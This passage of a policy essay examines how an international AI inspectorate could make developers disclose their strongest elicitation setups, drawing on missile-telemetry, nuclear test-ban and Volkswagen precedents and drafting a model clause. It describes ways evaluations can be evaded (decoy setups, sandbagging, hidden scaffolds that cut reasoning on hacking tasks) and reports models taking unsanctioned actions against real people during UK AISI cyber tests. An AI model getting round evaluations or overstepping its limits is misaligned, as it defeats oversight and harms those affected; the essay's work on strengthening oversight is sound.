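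The inspectorate can guard against a decoy by building and running its own setup, and recording the result, before it opens the developer's. It then runs the developer's setup on the same tasks and counts a task as solved if either setup solved it, so a decoy can't pull the final score below what the testers achieved alone. This requires a second round of testing in the same short window, so the inspectorate needs a competent general scaffold ready before it arrives.

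The Forum's report treats replication of a developer's tests and open-ended testing as separate functions that a developer may combine. It recommends replication particularly for results near a decision threshold, where an inspectorate would most want the developer's setup.

### What the duty cannot reach

Requiring developers to disclose their strongest setup would not reveal capabilities that they have not yet elicited, and a new scaffold can greatly improve a model's results. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaws. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

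OpenAI, which developed GPT-4 Turbo, did not build that scaffold. Requiring it to disclose its strongest setup would have revealed nothing unless its staff had already built something comparable. The requirement could even make matters worse if governments treated a pass under the "strongest known setup" as a guarantee, because a pass means only that the developer knows of no setup that would make the model fail.

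Companies and their critics agree that this is a reason to describe the result carefully. The safety framework quoted earlier treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound "rather than a ceiling" and commits the company to reassessing as techniques improve. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models trained for agentic tasks might depend less on scaffolds, though they called this very uncertain. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's scores with two scaffolds differed by 37 points, which suggests that scaffolds still matter a great deal, at least on some tasks.

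### What companies, evaluators and campaigners ask for

The Frontier Model Forum says that the access testers need depends on the kind of test. To replicate a result, they may need a near-identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, though the Forum says this is often hard to achieve. For open-ended tests, it says a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough, and a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Under these terms, a company would help testers reproduce the results it had reported, but would not have to disclose better results it had left unreported.

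Evaluators have mostly asked for access, information and time. Neither *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* nor the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, calls for a working copy of the strongest setup. Evaluators may have limited their requests to what they thought they could get from companies that were free to refuse.

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, propose a stricter rule in *Declare and Justify*. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and justify each one to outside experts. If the experts did not find that the assumptions hold with very high probability, development of high-risk systems would have to stop. A developer that disclosed nothing would fail this test.

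The experts would still need to see the developer's setups to judge whether the elicitation was adequate, so the proposal needs something like a disclosure duty. The proposal would also stop a great deal of development, since Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify the assumption for harm a model causes autonomously. They would accept that result, but states that want to keep building advanced models probably would not agree to it.

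*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other ways for a company to understate a model's abilities, which it calls sandbagging by companies. A company could give outsiders a weaker version, skip relevant tests, leave out key results or make the model unlearn a dangerous skill. A duty that covered only the setup would leave most of these tactics available, so the agreement also has to establish that the inspectors have the right model.

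### Letting the developer run the test

Instead of handing over its setup, the developer could run it on the inspectorate's tasks and return the answers. The developer would keep its secrets, use a serving system that already works, and draw on know-how that its engineers have never written down. But the inspectorate would still have to check that the developer used its strongest setup and ran it properly. The developer would therefore need to be obliged to use that setup, and inspectors would need to be able to watch the run.

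It also exposes the tasks. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) models an evaluator who knows fewer kinds of task than the developer does. In the model, if the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the developer trains for that test and neglects everything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a secret pool, the developer does best by improving on everything it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

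The advantage shrinks as the developer sees more tasks. In the model, the loss from this leakage is at most

4B × m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks shown so far, N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference in score that any task allows between two models. With 400 possible tasks and 40 shown at each inspection, the fraction m / (m + N) is 9% after one inspection, 50% after ten and 75% after thirty. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can limit the damage by continually correcting its selection to cover neglected areas. In their simulations, which used exam questions, the loss kept growing when the evaluator made no corrections, but rose and then fell when it did. Producing usable tests is slow, though. They note that HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

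Their developer wants high scores, while a developer facing a test of dangerous capabilities wants low ones, so the result does not carry over directly. Leaked tasks would still be a problem, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them. A developer that could not predict the tasks could weaken the dangerous ability in general, which the parties would welcome, or run the test with a poor setup, which secret tasks do not prevent. An inspectorate therefore needs both secret tasks and the strongest setup. If the developer runs the test itself, the inspectorate should treat every task it has sent the developer as public from then on.

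### More time and fine-tuning access instead

Developers could also give testers several months and permission to fine-tune the model, without having to disclose their own methods. This would preserve the testers' independence and protect the developers' secrets, and a good team might find a better setup than the developers' own. Fine-tuning would help most with abilities that prompting fails to elicit.

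A three-month test delays a release by three months, or else the model goes on sale before the testers have finished. Nobody has measured how quickly a skilled team catches up with a developer, so the parties could not say in advance how much time would be enough. Testers would also still depend on the developer for a helpful-only model and for the fine-tuning itself. Longer tests are worthwhile because of the unknown gap, but it is wasteful to spend the first weeks on things the developer could explain in an hour.

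### A lower limit

Finally, the parties could set the limit low enough to allow for the gap. If they fear a model that solves 50 tasks and believe that inspectors typically miss 23, they could restrict any model that solves 27 in the inspectors' tests. This needs no disclosure and is easy to administer.

The margin is hard to choose. Measured differences between setups range from about zero, in METR's comparison of coding tools, to 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 and 66 points for Project Naptime's scaffold on a single attempt. A margin large enough for the worst cases would restrict almost every model, but one that suits a typical case would miss them. A lower limit also treats honest and dishonest developers alike, since a model that can solve at most 35 tasks would face the same restriction as one whose developer hid that it could solve 54.

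Barnett and Thiergart criticise a related idea, the safety buffer between early warning signs and the dangerous capability. They argue that a better elicitation method could raise a model's performance on both at once, leaving no time to react.

A lower limit may work better as the default for developers that do not disclose. Suppose the limit is 30 tasks for a developer that refuses, and 50 for one that discloses its strongest setup or declares that it has nothing better than the inspectorate's. A model that solves 31 tasks under the inspectorate's setup would then be restricted if its developer stayed silent. A developer whose strongest setup solves 45 tasks would have good reason to disclose it, while one whose strongest setup solves 54 would gain nothing from silence, since its model would be restricted either way. The second developer could still lie by handing over a setup that solves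 45 and calling it the strongest, so this arrangement depends on the same checks as an outright duty to disclose. But it gives the parties a fallback when a state refuses to disclose a setup on security grounds.

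## How to write the duty into an agreement

Negotiators and regulators have written similar duties for missiles, nuclear tests and cars, requiring the inspected side to supply knowledge that outsiders needed to measure its system. None of these texts would fit AI unchanged, but their drafters faced many of the same choices, and we can learn from the wording that caused trouble.

### Missile telemetry

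When the United States and the Soviet Union tested long-range missiles, each missile radioed measurements such as its acceleration to its own engineers. If the other side could read this broadcast, called telemetry, it could estimate how much the missile carried and how many warheads it released. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned only encryption that "impedes verification". According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), American negotiators conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call". The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted much more from about 1981 and insisted that this was within the rules. *SALT Shakers* explains that the wording stayed vague because both sides wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because sharper limits would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept.

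START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, used lists instead of a general standard. FAS's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the rules, shows what the testing side had to supply:

- recordings of all telemetry broadcast in every flight test, within 65 days, with a note of any gaps
- a description of the data format, including "all information regarding encoding algorithms"
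- formulas for converting the data into physical quantities, but only those needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and warhead releases
- on request, the opportunity to acquire playback equipment, with training and spare parts

If the recipient could not process a tape, the testing side had 30 days to explain the fault or, if possible, send a new copy. The testing side could encrypt data only from retired missiles and from at most two flights a year of one existing type, and could never encrypt data about how the missile's stages worked. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* says that the list of format details was not exhaustive, so the testing side also had to provide any other information needed to describe the format.

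*Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reports that the American government found that Russia stayed within the treaty's central limits for all 15 years. Most disputes were about how to interpret the inspection rules, and some were still open when the treaty expired in 2009. According to the Washington Times (2010), a 2005 American report included a complaint about missing telemetry tapes, so even a detailed list did not guarantee delivery.

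The next treaty, New START, had a much smaller telemetry exchange. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) says that none of the treaty's limits depended on telemetry. Each side shared recordings from an equal number of launches, at most five a year, chosen by the launching side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports that each side shared data on a single launch from 2012. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its telemetry too, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. An AI agreement that let the inspected party choose which setup to show might build some trust, but it could not be used to verify a limit.

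The comparison with AI fails because anyone with a suitable antenna can record a missile's broadcast and compare it with the tape, whereas a scaffold on a developer's own servers emits no signal for outsiders to record. Flight tests are also rare and conspicuous, while a developer can run thousands of evaluations in a day.

### Underground nuclear tests

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Monitors estimated the yield from seismic waves with the formula

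M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier explosions of known yield. The bias correction accounts for differences in the ground between test sites. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the seismic waves, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965 for which the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

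The treaty's original protocol called for both sides to exchange calibration data, including the yields of two tests in each distinct testing area, but only after both had ratified. The United States delayed ratifying, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Meanwhile, American officials used a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 their government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine, who wanted a complete test ban, conclude that all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. If they are right, the lack of calibration data led to years of mistaken accusations.

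In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran experiments to check each other's measurement methods, with one explosion in each country, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The Americans' preferred on-site method measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet instruments had measured 140. An AI inspectorate could run a similar joint trial on harmless tasks before its first inspection, and should expect to find faults in its own methods too.

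Under the new 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), the testing side had to describe the rock, the water table and any "known voids" larger than a cubic metre near the measuring equipment. This was due at least 120 days before any test that inspectors planned to measure on site. The testing side also had to report changes immediately and answer requests for clarification within 30 days. It had to share the results of its own rock studies only if it had done any, but inspectors could survey the holes themselves and receive rock samples from up to ten depths.

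The protocol got very little use. It entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test. Soviet scientists did spend several weeks in 1991 monitoring preparations for an American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas*, but were not there for the blast.

This comparison is imperfect because rock stays the same and inspectors can drill into it, while a developer's knowledge changes from week to week and much of it is in people's heads. A Soviet government that was respecting the limit also gained from accurate measurement, but a developer whose model is over the limit gains from poor measurement.

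### Car emissions

American rules require a car maker seeking approval for a new model to list every "auxiliary emission control device". Such a device is any part of the design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature and changes how the emission controls work. The maker must also justify each device that makes the controls less effective and explain why it is not an illegal defeat device.

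Volkswagen left such a device off its list. Software in nearly half a million diesel cars recognised the official test and switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation. University researchers had found high emissions in road tests, and the company admitted the device only after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. The reporting duty did not expose the software, but it mattered later because false statements to the authorities were part of the criminal case in which the company pleaded guilty in 2017.

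The device was inside the car, so outsiders could buy the car and measure it on the road. A stronger scaffold is separate from the model, so a tester could examine the model for months without learning that the scaffold exists.

### Who is bound, and for which capabilities

An international agreement binds states, but companies hold most of the knowledge. The test ban applied to each state "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". Similar wording would make a state answerable for every developer on its territory and for its own military laboratories. To meet that duty, the state would need a domestic law that binds the developers and their contractors. Developers could instead sign directly with the inspectorate, much as they now make voluntary agreements with national institutes. This would be quicker, but it would leave out government laboratories and let companies withdraw whenever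 they liked.

The duty could cover everything the model can do or only a list of dangerous capabilities. A full duty avoids disputes over what is covered but exposes much commercial work unrelated to safety. A compromise could follow START I, which required a description of the format for nearly all of the broadcast data but the meaning of only the measurements relevant to the treaty. Similarly, a developer could supply message formats and serving instructions for the whole model, but prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning only for listed capabilities such as cyberattack and biological weapons.

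The list should name capabilities, not the purposes of the setups. A company's best hacking scaffold may well be its ordinary coding product, and a duty limited to "dangerous-capability evaluations" would miss it. The parties can put the list in an annex that a joint commission updates. START I allowed its commission to change the telemetry rules without a formal amendment if the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights.

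### What "strongest" means

The obvious definition is the highest score, but it ignores cost. Suppose a developer has run four setups on the same 100 hacking tasks (the figures are invented):

| Setup | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | $900 |
| B | 51 | $40 |
| C | 45 | $60 |
| D | 38 | $3 |

If the duty covers only the highest score, the inspectorate receives A. A hostile government could afford A, but a criminal group would probably use B, and the inspectorate would never see it. If the developer can choose the most "practical" setup, it might hand over D. The parties can avoid both results by agreeing on budget bands and requiring the strongest setup within each one:

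K(b) = the largest s(u) among known setups u with c(u) ≤ b

Here s(u) is the number of tasks that setup u solves, c(u) is its cost per task and b is the top of the band. With bands ending at $5, $50 and $1,000, the developer owes setups D, B and A. It never owes C, because B solves more tasks at a lower cost per task.

Rankings are also noisy. A score of 54 on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so setup B might be better than setup A despite scoring lower. The duty should cover any setup within, say, five points of the best in its band. A developer could then overwhelm the inspectorate with near-identical variants, so the inspectorate should be able to choose from a list.

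How the agreement should treat unreliable setups is harder to settle. If it ranks setups by their average score, the one that scored 58 and then 18 for Lencevicius averages 38 and ranks below a setup that reliably scores 45. But an attacker who can keep trying cares about the best run. Letting a setup qualify on its best recorded run would take little extra work, since the developer only hands over one more candidate and the inspectorate can measure its reliability itself.

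### What "known" means

The narrowest definition of what a developer knows covers only what it has on record by a certain date. This is easy to check, but it rewards a company for keeping poor records. The broadest definition covers anything any employee knows, which no company could honestly promise to disclose. Commercial contracts often use a definition between the two, making a party responsible for what it knows after proper inquiries.

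For AI, a setup could count as known if it appears in the developer's records, or if anyone who tests, tunes or operates the model for the developer knows of it. The developer would have to ask each of these people in writing. Even with 200 people, this would take only a few minutes each. Contractors should count, because otherwise a developer could hire another firm to do its best elicitation and leave the results with that firm.

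The test ban's protocol also used the word "known", for voids in the rock, but this did little harm because inspectors could look for voids themselves. An AI inspectorate has no comparable way to look, so it needs the wider definition.

The agreement also has to set a cut-off date. If that date falls long before the test, the inspectorate gets an outdated setup. The day of the handover is a better choice, and the developer should also have to report anything it finds later.

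### Failed attempts, and the form of the handover

A record of failed attempts would shorten the inspectorate's search and make it harder for a developer to claim falsely that it had searched. But full logs are bulky and sensitive, and staff may write less candidly if they expect inspectors to read everything. A reasonable compromise is a table with one line for each approach the developer tried, giving its score and the reason for dropping it. The inspectorate could ask for details, and because the test is short, the developer would have a few days to answer instead of the 30 allowed by the test ban's protocol.

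The developer could deliver the setup as a document, as running code or through a demonstration by its staff. A document is the easiest to review and protect, but small omissions can ruin a result, as Mavrin's long search for OpenAI's tool format showed. Running code avoids most of this problem, though it may not work on the inspectorate's machines. A demonstration passes on unwritten know-how but gives testers nothing to reuse in the next test.

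START I required a written description of the telemetry format, demonstrations of the tapes and playback equipment, and worked examples of the data. An AI agreement should require the same kinds of help, and should count the handover as complete only when the inspectorate has reproduced the developer's score on a set of practice tasks, within an agreed margin. Until then, the developer's engineers should have to keep helping.

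### Updates after the test

A developer may find a better elicitation setup a month after the model passes testing. Updates on a fixed schedule, like those in the EU's Code, are simple to run but can reach the inspectorate months late. Immediate notice of every small improvement would overwhelm both sides.

A threshold seems best, so that the developer reports a new setup once its score is a set amount above that of the last setup disclosed. Suppose the threshold is five points and the last disclosed setup scored 54. If the best score rises to 57 and then to 60, the developer has to report the setup that scored 60, because the total gain is six points. The developer should also report any gain, however small, that takes the model over the agreement's limit.

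The test ban's protocol had a rule of this kind. If the testing side raised a test's planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could reconsider whether to inspect. If it chose to inspect, the explosion had to wait at least 180 days. An AI agreement can't delay the release of a model that is already in use, but it can give the inspectorate the right to test the model again, and to suspend the earlier pass if the developer obstructs the new test.

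### A minimum search

A duty to disclose gives a developer a reason not to look for better setups, so the agreement has to remove any benefit of not knowing about them. The arms-control texts contain three ways to do this.

START I required a country to give the other side an acceleration profile of its missile, but let it use engineering estimates if it had made no measurements. An agreement could likewise require an AI developer to estimate in writing, for each listed capability, how much better a well-funded attacker might do. Nobody could verify the estimate at the time, but a developer whose estimates repeatedly proved far too low would have to explain why.

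The test ban's protocol let inspectors gather their own rock samples, so a side gained little by not studying its own rock. An AI agreement should likewise have inspectors do their own elicitation work in addition to using whatever the developer supplies.

The protocol also guaranteed a minimum amount of inspection. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could measure two of that country's largest tests on site that year, so its inspectors could still get practice.

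An AI agreement can go further and require a certain amount of effort. Setting that amount as a share of the developer's own product spending would keep up with new techniques better than a fixed list would. For example, if a developer spent 400 staff-weeks and $6 million in six months on improving the setup for its coding product, a 5% rate would require 20 staff-weeks and $300,000 for each listed capability. A fixed minimum would cover developers that spend little on their products. Companies can weaken this rule by relabeling spending.

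The inspectorate could also check the developer's results. If a free, published scaffold solves 45 practice tasks and the developer reports 31 as its best result, the developer has not made a serious effort. This standard is much easier to apply than an audit of staff time, but it is weak for capabilities with no good published scaffolds, such as those in biology, so the parties should use both.

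### A signed statement of completeness

Someone should sign for the developer. The agreement could require signatures from the head of each team that elicits the model's capabilities, and from a senior officer who confirms that all the teams have answered. If only a junior compliance officer signs, senior managers can say that they knew nothing, and a chief executive who signs alone can't know the details.

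The statement should also list what the developer did not check. It could include the assumptions behind the developer's evaluations, as Barnett and Thiergart propose. "We assume that no customer has a better setup" is more useful to an inspector than a bare claim of completeness, because an inspector can investigate it. The Volkswagen case suggests that a signature mainly helps to punish a lie after other evidence has exposed it, so the statement depends on the methods for checking that the developer held back nothing stronger.

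### A model clause

The following text is a starting point for negotiators. The numbers are placeholders.

1. Ten business days before a test, the inspected party shall give the inspectorate its strongest known setup for each listed capability in each budget band, and a list of every known setup that scores within five points of it. The inspectorate may request any setup on the list. It shall record a result with its own setup before it opens this material.
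2. One setup is stronger than another if its best recorded run on the model under test solves more of the same tasks. If the inspected party has never run two setups on the same tasks, it shall do so or hand over both.
3. A setup is known if, by the day of the handover, the records of the inspected party or its contractors describe it, or anyone who tests, tunes or operates the model for them knows of it. The inspected party shall ask each of these people in writing.
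4. The inspected party shall supply working code, written instructions, a table of failed attempts and a demonstration. Its staff shall help until the inspectorate reproduces the reported score within the agreed margin.
5. While the model remains in use, the inspected party shall report within 15 days any setup that scores five points more than the last one disclosed, or that takes the model over the limit.
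6. Before each test, the inspected party shall spend at least the agreed amount of staff time and computing on each listed capability, and shall match the best published setup.
7. The head of each relevant team and a senior officer shall sign a statement that the inspected party has met these duties, with any exceptions.

### Three hard cases

An engineer on the coding product team tries a new scaffold one evening. It solves six of eight practice hacking tasks, while the company's best official setup has solved four. She tells nobody and writes nothing down.

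Under paragraph 3, the setup counts as known because the employee operates the model. If "known" meant "on record", the company would not have to disclose the setup. Eight tasks are weak evidence, but paragraph 2 compares setups on the same tasks and hers did better, so the company must disclose it to the testers. If the company never asked her, it has broken the agreement.

If the company did ask and an employee forgot, punishing the company seems unfair and would discourage it from coming forward later. Paragraph 3 should therefore add: "A party that has asked everyone, and later learns of a setup that someone left out, does not breach this agreement if it hands over the setup at once." It should also forbid the company from penalising anyone for an answer. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows how easily staff can become afraid of talking to outsiders.

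Suppose the inspectorate is testing version 5 of a model, and the developer has a new scaffold that solves 70 tasks with version 5.1 but only 30 with version 5. Under paragraph 2, setups are compared on the model under test, so the developer does not have to share the new scaffold for this test. That seems right, as long as version 5.1 gets its own test.

Version 5.1 may be version 5 with some extra training. Fine-tuning is part of a setup, so version 5.1 could count as version 5 under a stronger setup. If the agreement treated every new version number as a new model, a developer could escape the duty by renumbering each fine-tuned copy. The agreement could say that extra training is part of the setup if it uses less than 1% of the computing power that trained the original. Above that threshold, the result is a new model and needs its own test, even if the developer uses it only internally.

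The SALT II treaty used a similar numerical line. It counted a missile as a "new type" if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload capacity differed by more than 5% from an existing missile's. The Soviet Union called its SS-25 a permitted update of the SS-13, while the American government said its payload capacity was 50% greater. The Soviet army's chief of staff replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one, but Moscow would not disclose the specifications. Both sides need the figures to apply a numerical line, so the developer should record the computing power used to produce each version and report it to the inspectorate.

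A security company that is a customer of the developer builds its own scaffold around the developer's model and solves 66 tasks, while the developer's best setup solves 54. One of the developer's account managers sees a demonstration, but the contract forbids the developer from sharing the customer's work.

An account manager does not test, tune or operate the model, so paragraph 3 covers the scaffold only if someone made a record of the demonstration, which leaves too much to chance. The paragraph would be better if it also covered anyone who helps customers use the model, without requiring the developer to search customers' private data for good setups. Customers would have good reason to object to such an intrusive search.

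The developer may have neither the code for a customer's scaffold nor the right to pass it on. It should still have to tell the inspectorate that the scaffold exists, what score it saw and who the customer is. The state can then use its own law to get the scaffold from the customer, and new customer contracts can allow disclosure to inspectors. If the customer is abroad and refuses, the inspectorate should report that it knows of a higher score it could not reproduce, rather than record a clean pass.

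The hardest case is when the customer is the inspected state's own intelligence agency. The agreement binds the state directly, but the state will probably refuse on grounds of secrecy. A general exception for national security would invite arguments like those over SALT II's encryption rule. START I instead allowed a small number of exceptions that the other side could count. An AI agreement might let each state withhold one setup a year if it declares that the setup exists and accepts a lower limit for that model.

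## How to hand over a setup without spreading it

Under a clause like this one, a developer has to give outsiders its code, its instructions and a table of its failed attempts, any of which could end up with a competitor, a rival state or a criminal. The inspectorate's held-out tasks need protecting too, because they lose their value once the developer has seen them. The agreement therefore has to settle where each side's material goes and who can read it.

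### What could leak, and who would gain

Competitors would gain most from scaffold code and fine-tuning recipes, which a rival state would also want. Criminals would probably gain most from knowing where the safeguards are weak. A log of internal tests may show which prompts got past the model's refusals, and a criminal could try those prompts on the public product without stealing anything. Test transcripts can be dangerous even without a model. If a model correctly explains during a test how to make a toxin, anyone who obtains the transcript has the instructions.

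Leaks can happen without theft. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the full model ended up on a public file-sharing network. In another case, a contractor left open a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

Their report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, contains a matrix that rates the risks of each kind of access. These are the ratings that bear on an elicitation setup:

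| What the tester can reach | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and other changes to the model | Tampering, bypassed safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
| Training data and methods | Rebuilding the capability elsewhere, accidental exposure | Tampering, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding the capability elsewhere, bypassed safeguards, stolen credentials |
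| Tools and scaffolding | Access that outlasts the test | Bypassed safeguards |
| System prompts and settings | None | Bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the test |

Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The ratings come from published research, known incidents and consultations with experts, some of them from AI companies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Their study does not cover access by government regulators.

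An inspectorate should be stricter than the matrix about protecting the scaffold's code. Hurel and colleagues use "scaffolding" to mean the tools, network connections and credentials around a model, so they don't rate the risk of a competitor copying the code. They also suggest making the developer responsible for all the technical security controls. That may suit a contractor's visit, but an inspectorate should be wary of it because it would let the inspected party build and run the test environment.

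### The inspectorate's secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this two-sided problem a formal definition. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same two sets with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

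P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. In an inspection, the inspectors need the developer's scaffold and fine-tuning recipe. The developer does not need to know the inspectors' tasks, but it does need to know that the inspectors are staying within the agreed limits and handling its material safely. The easiest way to find out is to watch them, which also shows the developer the tasks.

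Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this promise, or whether anyone could verify it. Leaked tasks are also a problem in themselves if they contain sensitive material, as cybersecurity tasks may.

One objection is that developers should see how evaluators work so that they can help. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could have helped the evaluator now called METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits, and that independence may be worth the effort of rediscovering what the developer already knows. An inspectorate can avoid most of that effort by having the developer's engineers hand over the setup, help the inspectors run it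 on practice tasks, and leave before the inspectors open the held-out tasks.

### On the developer's premises

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) consider on-site testing the most secure format because the model's weights and data never leave the building. They also call it currently unfeasible as a general rule. No AI body has the standing of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and states may see foreign inspectors as spies. In the meantime, they recommend voluntary visits. METR's team at Anthropic is now an example.

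The simplest form is a reading room. Inspectors read the code, recipes and logs on a computer without a network connection, and the developer checks their notes for agreed categories of secrets before they leave. This works well for long material, since nobody can memorise thousands of fine-tuning examples, but not for short secrets such as OpenAI's two ARC-AGI-3 settings, which fit into one sentence and are easy to remember. Inspectors learn how the setup is built but not whether it works, and the developer could show them an old version or leave a file out. Evaluators already use this method, for example when METR read internal documents for its review of Anthropic's risk report.

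Inspectors can also run the setup on the developer's machines, where they can learn what it can do and try to improve it. Tlaie and Farrell describe a form of this access that lets testers run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. Less of the setup leaks this way, though inspectors may still leave with ideas and transcripts. A forgotten account could also stay open after the visit, but credentials that expire automatically easily prevent this.

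This form is already common. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the British institute tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with deep non-public access, including helpful-only versions. The weakness of this form is that the developer controls the machines, so it could substitute a weaker model, slow the system down or record the tasks. Volkswagen needed software to detect a test, but as Bucknall and colleagues note, an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system. The European Commission can require a provider to switch off its logging, but the provider could claim to have done so and keep a copy.

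A developer with a very sensitive setup may insist that its own staff run it while inspectors watch. Almost nothing about the setup leaks, but the developer sees every task. The inspectors learn the score and can pick up some know-how by asking questions. This arrangement should be a last resort, because an operator could spoil a run with one wrong setting that an observer would struggle to notice. It needs no new technology, but no published inspection appears to have relied on it.

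Every test on the developer's machines also uses up tasks. Suppose an inspectorate has 600 secret hacking tasks and needs 200 for each inspection. If the developer can read them, the inspectorate has enough for three inspections of that developer. Under an international agreement, it may have enough for only three inspections of the whole country, because the state could pass the tasks to its other developers.

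### A sealed joint environment

The two sides could instead put the model and the test on machines that neither controls alone. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes a version in which a trusted third party receives both and runs the test on the model. Nothing is encrypted during the run, so both sides depend entirely on the third party's honesty and security. Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist such an intermediary because of the control they would lose.

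In an inspection, the steps might be as follows:

1. The two sides choose the machines together and disconnect them from all outside networks.
2. The developer loads the model and its setup, and its engineers get them working on practice tasks.
3. Both sides record a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The engineers leave, and the inspectors load the held-out tasks and run the test.
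5. Both sides check the score sheet, which is the only thing that leaves the room, and then destroy the storage drives together.

In the last step, the developer's representative would have to see scores but no task text. Inspectors would learn as much as they would on the developer's own machines, and could also change the scaffold without being watched. The developer could still bring a weakened model or an inferior setup, but could not alter either after the hashes were recorded. If the room is outside the developer's premises, the weights have to leave the premises, which most developers would refuse. A room inside the premises, with machines that the inspectorate has examined, avoids this.

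I know of no published test of a leading closed model in such a room. Isolating a model is also difficult. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports that models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cyber tests. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its security changes and "the work that remains". A developer could reasonably ask to see the inspectorate's security before handing over its strongest setup.

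### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties can use one without trusting each other. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of all the software the enclave is running. The developer and the tester each compare this signed hash with the one they expect. If it matches, they send in their material encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory. The protection holds as long as the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude and nobody steals the chip's secrets.

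The hash is reassuring only if both sides know what the software does, but each may have code it wants to hide. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out the secret parts. A program then checks that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester can be confident that the developer's hidden code is not copying the tasks, without reading that code.

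This check protects the tasks but does not ensure an honest test. A hidden scaffold could recognise hacking tasks and cut the model's reasoning short on them without sending any data out. The inspector would learn the score but could not read the setup or improve it. Scaffolds also need to run commands and call tools. Allowing only a list of harmless mathematical functions would block this, so the whole test environment would have to be inside the enclave.

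Two pilots have tested enclaves for AI evaluation. In the first, in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides replaced their secrets with public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of machine time. The tester could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) treats the trial as evidence that a government body and a company can share control over an evaluation, since each could approve or refuse every computation. That seems right, although neither side was protecting real secrets.

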